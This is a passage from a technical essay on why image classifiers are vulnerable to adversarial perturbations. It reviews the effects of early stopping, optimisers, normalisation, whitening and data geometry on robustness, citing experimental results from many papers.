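At t = 5.3 the weights point in exactly the direction of the best robust classifier for this budget. That classifier is (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, which has the same direction as the ridge regression solution (S + τI)⁻¹μ. Along each eigenvector of S with eigenvalue q, ridge regression keeps a fraction q/(q + τ) of the final weight. If we set τ = 1/t, the fraction that gradient training has learned by time t is between 1 and 1.3 times as large.

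In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) also match t to 1/τ. They prove that the risk of the early-stopped solution is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every stopping time, whatever the features. Their result concerns ordinary risk, but the matching works for robustness too. The best ridge penalty for a budget of 0.25 is τ = 0.194, so the matched stopping time is t = 5.2.

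With two features, training passes through the best robust direction for every budget, but with more features it generally only comes close. In both cases, someone has to choose the stopping time based on the attack, because standard accuracy on fresh data gives no reason to stop at time 5.3.

The effect of early stopping also depends partly on the class means, because they are part of S. Each eigenvalue of S is the variance along its eigenvector plus the squared mean along it, so a direction is slow only if both are small. The two problems in which both features have variance 1 and correlation 0.95 show the effect of the means. With means ±(1, 0.8), where the adversary can cancel the class difference along the low-variance direction, the slow direction takes 59 times as long as the fast one. In the suppressor example, with means ±(1, 0), it takes 6 times as long.

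### When slow learning does harm

Learning a slow direction can still make the classifier more robust. If the precise feature had a mean of 0.5, twice the budget, training to the end would raise robust accuracy from 83.4% to 99.6%. The slow direction would still take 17 times as long to learn as the fast one, so stopping early would leave the classifier less robust.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that this is the usual situation. In their model, the classes overlap in the high-variance directions but have a gap between them in the low-variance ones. They prove that the number of gradient steps needed to learn the low-variance weights grows with the ratio of the high variance to the low variance. A classifier can therefore reach a low loss while its boundary still runs close to the data.

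To test this, they trained convolutional networks without adversarial examples for far longer than usual. The training loss was near zero after about 10 epochs (passes through the data), but measured robustness kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It rose faster with KFAC, an approximate second-order method that takes larger steps where the loss is flat. On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 epochs, the network kept about 60% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. They compare this with 47% for an adversarially trained network in earlier work.

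I would expect these numbers to fall under a better attack.

Haldar and colleagues used only one attack, projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the loss. When the loss is almost zero, that gradient can be too small for the attack to work, even if adversarial examples are close by.

### Optimisers that rescale each step

The adaptive optimisers Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Without the averaging, every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. In the running example, this sign descent raises both weights at equal speed. The noisy feature's weight stops rising after a total movement of 0.45, while the precise feature's weight moves 3.33, about seven times as far, to reach its final value. The classifier ends at the same likelihood rule, and in this example the rescaling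 does not remove the early robust phase. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 is 80.0% from the first step and still about 76% after 45% of training.

If several classifiers have the same lowest loss, however, the optimiser can affect which one training reaches. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, analyse linear regression on inputs that have no variance at some frequencies. Weight at those frequencies doesn't change the ordinary loss, but an adversary can exploit it. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along a frequency with variance s² by 1 − ηs², where η is the step size, so the starting weight stays unchanged where the variance is zero.

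Sign descent can add weight in low-variance directions. Suppose images have two pixels and vary only along (2, 1). The gradient is then always a multiple of (2, 1), but sign descent steps along (1, 1). For every three units it moves along (2, 1), it moves one unit along the perpendicular direction, where the data never vary and nothing in the loss corrects it. In Ma and colleagues' three-dimensional example, this raises the adversarial risk by about 15%.

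The differences between networks were larger. Ma and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 18-layer residual networks on five other image data sets, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSProp. They tested the networks against an ensemble of attacks and averaged the results over three runs. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy.

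| Data and attack | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 98.7% / 31.5% | 99.1% / 8.8% | 98.9% / 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.2% / 24.3% | 91.0% / 6.0% | 91.2% / 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.2 | 90.2% / 37.6% | 90.7% / 29.6% | 90.5% / 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, ℓ2 0.2 | 92.2% / 27.9% | 93.4% / 16.0% | 93.6% / 15.2% |
| Imagenette, ℓ2 1.0 | 89.4% / 44.1% | 89.8% / 31.5% | 89.8% / 30.3% |

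Random noise in the lowest band of frequencies hurt all three kinds of network about equally. Noise at higher frequencies, where images have little variance, hurt the Adam and RMSProp networks more. Removing over half of the frequency components from the training images barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks may gain no accuracy from much of this extra sensitivity. It is more like sensitivity to the useless third feature added to the running example than sensitivity to the precise feature.

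Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to larger Lipschitz constants, which limit how far a network's output can move when its input changes. They multiplied the layers' constants to get an upper bound for each network, and networks trained with SGD had the lowest bound on every data set. The bound is loose, though. On CIFAR-100, the SGD and Adam bounds were 40.4 and 41.9, while average robust accuracy differed by 10 points.

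*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2019) gives an earlier, more extreme linear example. As the number of training examples n grows, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the adaptive solution shrinks like 1/√n, while the perturbation needed to fool the SGD solution approaches 1. But the adaptive solution assigns every new input to the same class, so it is a poor model of accurate but fragile networks. Khoury's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also favoured the non-adaptive methods.

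### Batch normalisation

For each unit in a network, batch normalisation subtracts the mean over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, it normally uses averages recorded during training in place of the batch statistics.

When the inputs of the running example are divided by their standard deviations, the slow direction takes only 4.4 times as long as the fast one. After the first step, the precise feature has 8 times the weight of the noisy one, measured in the original features, and the classifier has a standard accuracy of 97.9% and a robust accuracy of 67.6%. Without rescaling, training starts at a standard accuracy of 85.1% and a robust accuracy of 78.4%. The final classifier is the same in both cases.

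Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found the same combination of slightly higher standard accuracy and much lower robustness in networks. In an eight-layer network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, batch normalisation raised standard accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.03, in standardised pixel units, from 27% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, it raised standard accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% and lowered robust accuracy from 52.9% to 35.7%. Among pretrained ImageNet networks of the same family, the normalised versions lost 8.5 to 11 points more top-5 accuracy under attack than the unnormalised versions.

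Weight decay had the opposite effect. On MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, it raised a small network's robust accuracy from 53% to 88% without batch normalisation, and from 9% to 66% with it. This improvement is expected under the Gaussian model, where weight decay is a ridge. Galloway and colleagues attribute the harm from batch normalisation to a loss of information about distances between inputs, rather than to faster learning of low-variance directions.

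Another explanation concerns the recorded averages. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) points out that adversarial inputs have a different distribution from the data used to estimate them, and proposes a modified layer. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found similar drops with methods that normalise each image separately and need no recorded averages. Their results for a 50-layer network, under an ℓ2 attack of 0.25, were:

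| Normalisation | CIFAR-10, standard / robust | ImageNet, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.2% / 29.2% | 71.6% / 28.0% |
| batch | 95.6% / 9.2% | 76.5% / 19.5% |
| instance | 93.4% / 10.8% | 68.0% / 13.7% |
| layer | 90.4% / 7.2% | 71.1% / 17.4% |
| group | 92.6% / 6.4% | 74.7% / 20.3% |

Layer normalisation lowered standard accuracy too, so the lost robustness is not always the price of a more accurate classifier.

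Benz and colleagues also found that the optimiser made little difference, which seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues. However, Benz and colleagues compared optimisers by how much the input gradient changes under small perturbations, and a gradient can be both stable and large.

Batch normalisation has less effect, or a different one, in adversarial training. Benz and colleagues saw no effect on robustness when all the training images were adversarial. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that batch normalisation becomes an obstacle when clean and adversarial images share a layer's statistics, and that using separate layers for each kind fixes this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed it from a 50-layer ImageNet network. Standard accuracy rose from 59.3% to 74.1% and robust accuracy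 from 13.6% to 23.6%.

### Whitening

Whitening goes further than dividing by standard deviations, because it also removes correlations. Training on S^(−1/2)x therefore learns every direction at the same rate. In the original features, the weights are

w(t) = (1 − e^(−t))S⁻¹μ

These point along the likelihood rule from the first step, so in the running example robust accuracy is 49.9% throughout training and early stopping gives no protection. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix. That matrix is S here, so Newton's method has the same effect.

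Whitening does not reduce standard accuracy when data is unlimited, but it can when there are few examples. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove that models whose first layer is fully connected can generalise only through the matrix of inner products between examples. If there are at least as many features as examples, full whitening can make all the training examples perpendicular and equally long, which leaves nothing in that matrix to learn from. Their experiments suggest regularised second-order methods as a compromise, with faster training and less information lost.

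### The order of learning in deep networks

In a deep network, the order of learning need not follow the variance of the inputs. With two linear layers, each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. If all the weights start small, a component of the combined map grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate that depends on how strongly it correlates with the target. For two classes and a single output, μ is again the first direction to grow.

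*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) gives an example with several outputs and whitened inputs, so every input direction has the same variance. Gradient flow still learns the components one after another, starting with the strongest. Whitening does not remove the order of learning in such a model, although it does in the one-layer case.

The choice of optimiser can remove this order of learning. Muon, a recent optimiser, orthogonalises each matrix of updates, so that strong and weak components move at the same speed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that Muon learns all features simultaneously, while SGD learns them in order of strength, and that Muon can therefore miss structure that generalises. According to *From Parallel to Sequential*, the noise from small batches restores the sequential order. These findings do not establish whether Muon makes ordinarily trained networks more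 fragile. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares optimisers under adversarial training, where Muon gave much more robust networks than AdamW, a variant of Adam, and was competitive with SGD. In adversarial training, however, the loss penalises fragile features, so learning them early should matter less.

Benz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the order in which networks learn features in ordinary training. They built images in which the robust features indicate one class and the non-robust features another. A network with batch normalisation first followed the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them within a few epochs, but by the end it agreed more with the non-robust ones. Without batch normalisation, the network followed the robust features throughout. On images whose labels matched only the non-robust features, a network without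 batch normalisation learned nothing, while one with it began to learn after about 25 epochs.

This matches the Gaussian model, in which the classifier learns robust features first and fragile ones later, and normalisation speeds up the second stage. But Benz and colleagues sorted features by robustness rather than by variance, and batch normalisation acts on hidden units, whose variances can differ greatly from those of the pixels.

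Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, describe how normalisation could also amplify low-variance directions after training. If the inputs in a batch hardly vary in one direction, each layer can enlarge that variation relative to the others by rotating the data and dividing every unit by its own spread, and the effect compounds from layer to layer. They prove that the network's sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix stretches its input. This is a worst case for specially chosen weights and inputs, and randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs showed no such growth.

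They also tested a 56-layer CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, treating each image as a matrix of pixels. Noise that changed only the strength of patterns already in the image did much less damage than equally strong noise that added new ones. Most of the added patterns have little variance in natural images, so networks without normalisation may well be sensitive to them too.

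## Networks trained on data whose best classifier is known

If networks were fragile only because they approximate the likelihood rule, they would be robust on any data whose most accurate classifier is robust. Researchers cannot test this on photographs, because nobody knows the most accurate classifier for them. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, instead trained networks on artificial images drawn from distributions they defined themselves.

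The simplest data set has two classes, each made of one photograph of a face with independent noise of equal strength added to every pixel value. The data follow the isotropic Gaussian model exactly, in 49,152 dimensions. The likelihood rule classifies along μ, and no classifier is more robust to Euclidean perturbations. Fooling this rule takes a large, visible change to the face, but a convolutional network trained on the same images was still vulnerable to small changes.

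The data meet every assumption of the Gaussian account, but the network did not learn the likelihood rule that the account assumes it learns. This can't be seen from the network's accuracy because, unlike in the running example, the two faces are so far apart compared with the noise that many different classifiers make almost no errors.

### Faces and digits from a known distribution

To make more realistic images, Richardson and Weiss fitted a mixture of factor analysers to each class. This model describes a class as a collection of Gaussian clouds, each spread out along a few directions and almost flat in all the others. The covariance of a cloud is AAᵀ + σ²I, where A has ten columns for faces and six for digits, and σ² is the small variance left in the remaining directions. They drew new images from the fitted mixtures to create 12 data sets of faces, such as smiling against not smiling,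 and three of MNIST digits. Since both class densities are known, the best classifier compares them, and it is right almost 100% of the time. The images are somewhat blurred but close enough to real ones that networks trained on them scored only about 5 points lower on real photographs than networks trained on real photographs.

Suppose σ is the same in every cloud and close to zero, and all the matrices A have the same singular values. The best classifier then assigns an input to the class of the cloud whose flat sheet is nearest, so an attack has to cover at least half the distance between sheets of opposite classes. The classifier is therefore robust if the sheets are far apart, even though it relies almost entirely on directions of tiny variance, as in the suppressor example. In the earlier formulas, with a shared covariance AAᵀ + σ²I, the distance from a class mean to the boundary likewise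 tends, as σ shrinks, to the length of the part of μ perpendicular to the sheet, which is half the distance between the two sheets.

The best classifier becomes fragile when one class varies much less than the other along the same direction. Take a single feature with mean zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.01 in one and 1 in the other. The best rule picks the narrow class whenever the feature is within 0.03 of zero, and it is right 98.7% of the time. A perturbation of 0.03 can move any input of the narrow class out of that interval. When perturbations of up to 0.05 are allowed, robust accuracy is 46.8%, and all the inputs that are still classified correctly come from the wide class.

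Richardson and Weiss prove more generally that if the smallest variance of one class goes to zero while the other class varies in every direction, almost every input of the first class ends up arbitrarily close to the boundary. Low variance is again the cause, but here the classes have different covariances, and the fragility can occur even when their means are equal. Much of this fragility is avoidable. Widening the interval in the example from 0.03 to 0.08 lowers standard accuracy to 96.8% but raises robust accuracy to 94.7%.

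They built symmetric data sets, in which every cloud has σ = 0.01, and asymmetric ones, in which each class also has one broad cloud with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Fooling the best classifier for male and female faces took an average Euclidean change of 3.3 on the symmetric data and 0.9 on the asymmetric data. For the digits 0 and 6, the figures were 3.0 and 0.5. On faces, changes averaging less than 1.5 are almost invisible.

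### What the networks learned

The symmetric data are the more informative test, because their best classifier is robust. Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks and two kinds of support vector machine on them, one linear and one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The RBF kind classifies an input by a weighted vote of training examples, whose influence decreases with Euclidean distance from the input. The table gives the average length of a successful perturbation.

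| Task | Best classifier | Convolutional network | Linear machine | RBF machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The networks were at least 98% accurate on all 15 data sets and more fragile than the best classifier on every one. Adding layers or filters, or training on up to a million images, made no significant difference. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on robustness, produced a robust network at only one of the settings tested, and that network was clearly less accurate than the best classifier.

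The figures for the RBF machines are less reliable than they look, because the averages count only successful attacks, and the attack failed on 4% to 26% of images, depending on the task. The attack also follows the gradient until the label changes, which may not be the shortest path to the boundary. For the best classifier, the result can be checked against theory, which puts male and female images on average 6.2 from the nearest sheet of the other class, about twice the perturbation that the attack needed. No such check is available for the RBF machines. On real CIFAR-10 images, they were again harder to fool than the networks, but about 7 percentage points less accurate.

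Still, the comparison between the network and the best classifier is hard to dismiss, and it contradicts the idea that a network is fragile only when the best classifier is fragile too.

### Averaging over clusters

Training can miss a robust classifier even when the data have no low-variance directions. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies classes that each consist of several clusters, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. The k cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and have length √d, so any two are √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest centre therefore has its boundary √(d/2) from each centre.

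Li and colleagues prove that when gradient descent trains a two-layer network from small weights, each hidden unit's weights converge instead to a weighted average of the cluster centres. A linear rule shows why averaging reduces robustness. Suppose its weight vector w is the sum of all the centres of class +1 minus the sum of all those of class −1. Each centre then has a score of size d, while w has length √(kd), so the boundary is only √(d/k) from each centre. With ten clusters, that is less than half the distance under the nearest-centre rule. The adversary can change the input along all the cluster features at once, although each input contains only one of them.

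Here, the assumption that each class is a single Gaussian fails. Both classifiers are almost perfectly accurate when d is large, so ordinary test accuracy does not distinguish them. Li and colleagues prove that when the labels identify each input's cluster as well as its class, a two-layer network learns the clusters separately and withstands perturbations of order √d. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) had already shown, for similar data, that two-layer networks trained by gradient flow generalise well but are not robust, even though robust classifiers exist.

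Averaging may explain part of what Richardson and Weiss saw on their mixtures, but it cannot explain their results on the data set with two faces, where each class has one cluster and the average is the right answer.

### Directions in which the data never vary

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, take low variance to its limit. Their inputs lie exactly on a flat subspace, leaving ℓ of the d input directions with zero variance. The network is

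N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ·ReLU(wᵢᵀx)

with m hidden units and fixed output weights uᵢ = ±1/√m. Training changes each wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs, all of which lie in the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value for ever, as in the linear regression example of Ma and colleagues.

The harm this does depends on how many units are active. With the standard initialisation, each entry of wᵢ starts with variance 1/d. If k units are active at an input, the perpendicular part of the input gradient is a sum of k random vectors, and its expected squared length is kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that the squared length is at least half of this with high probability. With half the units active and half the directions unused, the perpendicular part has a typical length of 0.5. An input with coordinates of order 1 has length of order √d, but the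 network's output at the training points nearest its boundary grows much more slowly with d. A perturbation that is tiny relative to the input can therefore be enough to change the predicted class.

None of this comes from a predictive feature. Every clean input has the value zero along these directions, so they cannot correlate with the label. The leftover weights don't depend on the training data either, so shuffling the labels would not change them. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues distinguishes vulnerability caused by leftover weights from vulnerability caused by predictive features. A second network trained on inputs that were perturbed along unused directions and given random new labels could learn the perturbations, but it would do no better than chance on clean test inputs, which don't contain them. The second networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 images did far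 better than chance, so leftover weights cannot fully explain the vulnerability there.

The Gaussian account assumes that Σ has an inverse, but here it has none because the data leave some directions unused, with zero variance. The natural substitute, the pseudo-inverse, inverts only the non-zero variances and gives the unused directions no weight. The trained network is fragile along the unused directions because the loss does not determine its weights there.

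A further theorem shows that one direction works for every input. A perturbation along it flips the answer at x if its length is about

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ counts the active units that vote for the other class. The constants are large. With half the directions unused and a quarter of the units in k′, the length is 64·|N(x)|. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m−1)·log(m²d), which for a network of just 100 hidden units means more than 130,000 input dimensions if half of them are unused. It is best read as a statement about very high dimensions, while the result on the gradient holds without this condition.

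Smaller initial weights shrink the leftover part of the weights in proportion. Weight decay also shrinks it, multiplying it by a factor just below one at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested the initial scale on a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made both unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the subspace harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

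Real images do not lie exactly on a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary a little along the rest, and training can slowly change the weights there. In the linear model of the previous section, an initial weight along a direction with variance q decays as e^(−qt) over training time t, so after finite training a network probably has both leftover initial weight and learned weight in low-variance directions. Leftover weights may also explain the two-face result, although the proofs cover only fully connected networks and inputs without noise.

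*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from larger networks. It studies how many dimensions are filled by the set of inputs that a network recognises as a given class. Across models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks, the squared distance from random noise images to these sets was about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. A network that leaves many directions unconstrained should have large sets that lie close to any input, but this pattern would arise whatever had left those directions unconstrained.

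### When low dimension makes the best classifier robust

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion from similar data. They draw a hidden vector z with k entries from N(yν, I), where ν is the hidden class mean, and the classifier receives the d-entry vector x = Wz. (They also allow an increasing function to be applied to each entry of Wz.) The most accurate classifier uses the pseudo-inverse of the covariance WWᵀ, so it puts no weight outside the column space of W. Its standard accuracy is Φ(‖ν‖₂).

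Let s be the smallest singular value of W, which is also the smallest non-zero standard deviation of the data in any principal direction. A Euclidean attack with budget ε can lower the score by at most ε/s of its standard deviations, and the robust accuracy is therefore at least

Φ(‖ν‖₂ − ε/s)

Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the gap between standard and robust accuracy vanishes as ε/s goes to zero. This fits the Gaussian account well. The best classifier is robust because every direction has either zero or large variance.

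The dimension matters through s. If each of the d coordinates has variance 1 and the total variance is spread evenly over k directions, s equals √(d/k). For MNIST, d is 784 and one estimate of the intrinsic dimension is 14, which would make s about 7.5. With ‖ν‖₂ = 2 and a budget of 1, standard accuracy is then 97.7% and robust accuracy is at least 96.9%. With k = d, the guaranteed robust accuracy falls to 84.1%. The higher guarantee depends largely on the even spread, however. The variance of real images declines gradually from one component to the next, so the smallest non-zero variance is tiny. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, ε√k has to vanish in this example, so raising d doesn't help.

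The theorem also applies only to the best classifier. Classifying by the first coordinate alone, for example, leaves a gap that never closes. For a general linear classifier, the condition contains an extra factor of 1/√(1 − q), where q is the share of the weights' squared length that lies outside the subspace. If q is 99%, the factor is 10. The weights outside the subspace are the leftover weights of Melamed and colleagues. The two papers are consistent because a robust classifier exists but ordinary training may not find it. Adversarial training does find one in the linear case. Weight outside the subspace increases the norm inside the loss without changing any clean margin, so the optimum has no such weight, even though the learner is not given W.

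### How far apart real classes are

In the Gaussian model, some loss of accuracy under attack is unavoidable because the classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether image classes overlap by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance they found after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

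| Data set | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual budget ε | Training distance in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

All the distances are more than twice the perturbation budget. If classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class makes no errors under any perturbation smaller than r, because the perturbed input is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. Gaussian classes never meet this separation condition, because their tails extend forever.

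However, a separated sample can come from overlapping classes. This happens in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Matched to the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the model has 3,072 Gaussian coordinates with class means of ±0.054, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.108 and 50,000 examples. Any two examples differ a great deal in at least one coordinate, and by my calculation the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 3.8 apart. That is 35 times the budget, a wider margin than in any of the image datasets except perhaps Restricted ImageNet. Yet no classifier with 99% standard accuracy in this model has more than 19% robust accuracy. In high dimensions, separation in a sample mostly shows that some function could memorise that sample robustly.

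Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole distribution, though they expect this to be possible on the test sets. The networks they trained fell well short of that. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 93% robust accuracy on the training images but 44% on the test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to TRADES raised its robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering standard accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, where the classes are 36 perturbation budgets apart, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 8% to 82% and lowered standard accuracy by only 3 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining trade-off to the training methods, but the results would be much the same if the classes overlapped in the regions between the sampled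 images.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimates that, on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the lowest possible standard error is 3.1% to 5.2% and the lowest possible robust error is 25.0% to 32.7%. The robust error for CIFAR-10 is for an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255. Any estimate of these limits, whether high or low, has to assume something about images outside the sample.

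### Gaussian classes inside a network

The classes may be Gaussian in some other representation of the images rather than in the pixels. If they were Gaussian in a network's last layer, the exact results could describe how the network finally classifies an input.

The features of ordinary networks are not Gaussian. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) tested the 2,048 features of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and every one failed a test of normality. This is little evidence about single classes, because a mixture of many Gaussian classes would fail too. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) made a more relevant comparison by subtracting each class mean first, and found that the features of two image transformers, SwinV2-B and DeiT3, still had much heavier tails than a Gaussian with shared covariance allows. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and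 Farvardin, 2024) found long tails across several convolutional architectures, and the tails grew longer with depth. Heavy tails put more inputs near the boundary than Φ predicts, and the best classifier is then generally no longer linear.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, therefore train the representation to be Gaussian. They freeze an adversarially trained image encoder and add a few layers that output 128 numbers. The loss for these layers pushes the classes apart and makes each one isotropic, and for ImageNet it also penalises departures from a Gaussian shape. The classifier compares Gaussian densities, with a separate covariance for each class. They use the difference between the two highest scores to derive a radius within which the predicted class cannot change. For two classes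 with equal covariances, this radius is the exact distance to the boundary of the likelihood rule.

Their main theorem covers representations that are only approximately Gaussian. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the fitted mixture is at most κ, certified accuracy is at most √(κ/2) lower on the true distribution than on the mixture. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 points, κ must be at most 0.005, which is very hard to achieve in 128 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Even if the representation were perfectly Gaussian, estimating each class's mean and full covariance from that many images would produce an expected divergence of about 0.9, and the bound on the loss would then be about 66 points.

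Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passes Mardia's test, which checks skewness and tail weight. They give average scores of 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for ImageNet but don't define these scores. If they are p-values, they count against normality at the usual 5% level.

Even if the classes were Gaussian in the representation, the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues would not apply directly, because the adversary perturbs pixels. A pixel change δ moves the representation by approximately Jδ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. The theorem allows many shapes for the set of perturbations but requires the same set for every input, and J varies from image to image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues address this by dividing the radius by a local Lipschitz constant, the most by which the encoder can stretch a small change near the image. They estimate this constant from sampled gradients.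 If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large, so their certified accuracies are only as reliable as the estimates.

On CIFAR-10, those certified accuracies are 84.5% for a Euclidean budget of 0.25, 78.2% for 0.5 and 40.5% for 1.0, with 90.1% accuracy on clean images. The 78.2% figure conflicts with the 2024 estimate that no classifier can have a robust error below 25% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of only 0.43, so a classifier that withstands every Euclidean change of up to 0.5 on 78.2% of images has a robust error of at most 21.8% at that ℓ∞ budget. Either the classes overlap less than the estimate implies, or some of the certificates are wrong.
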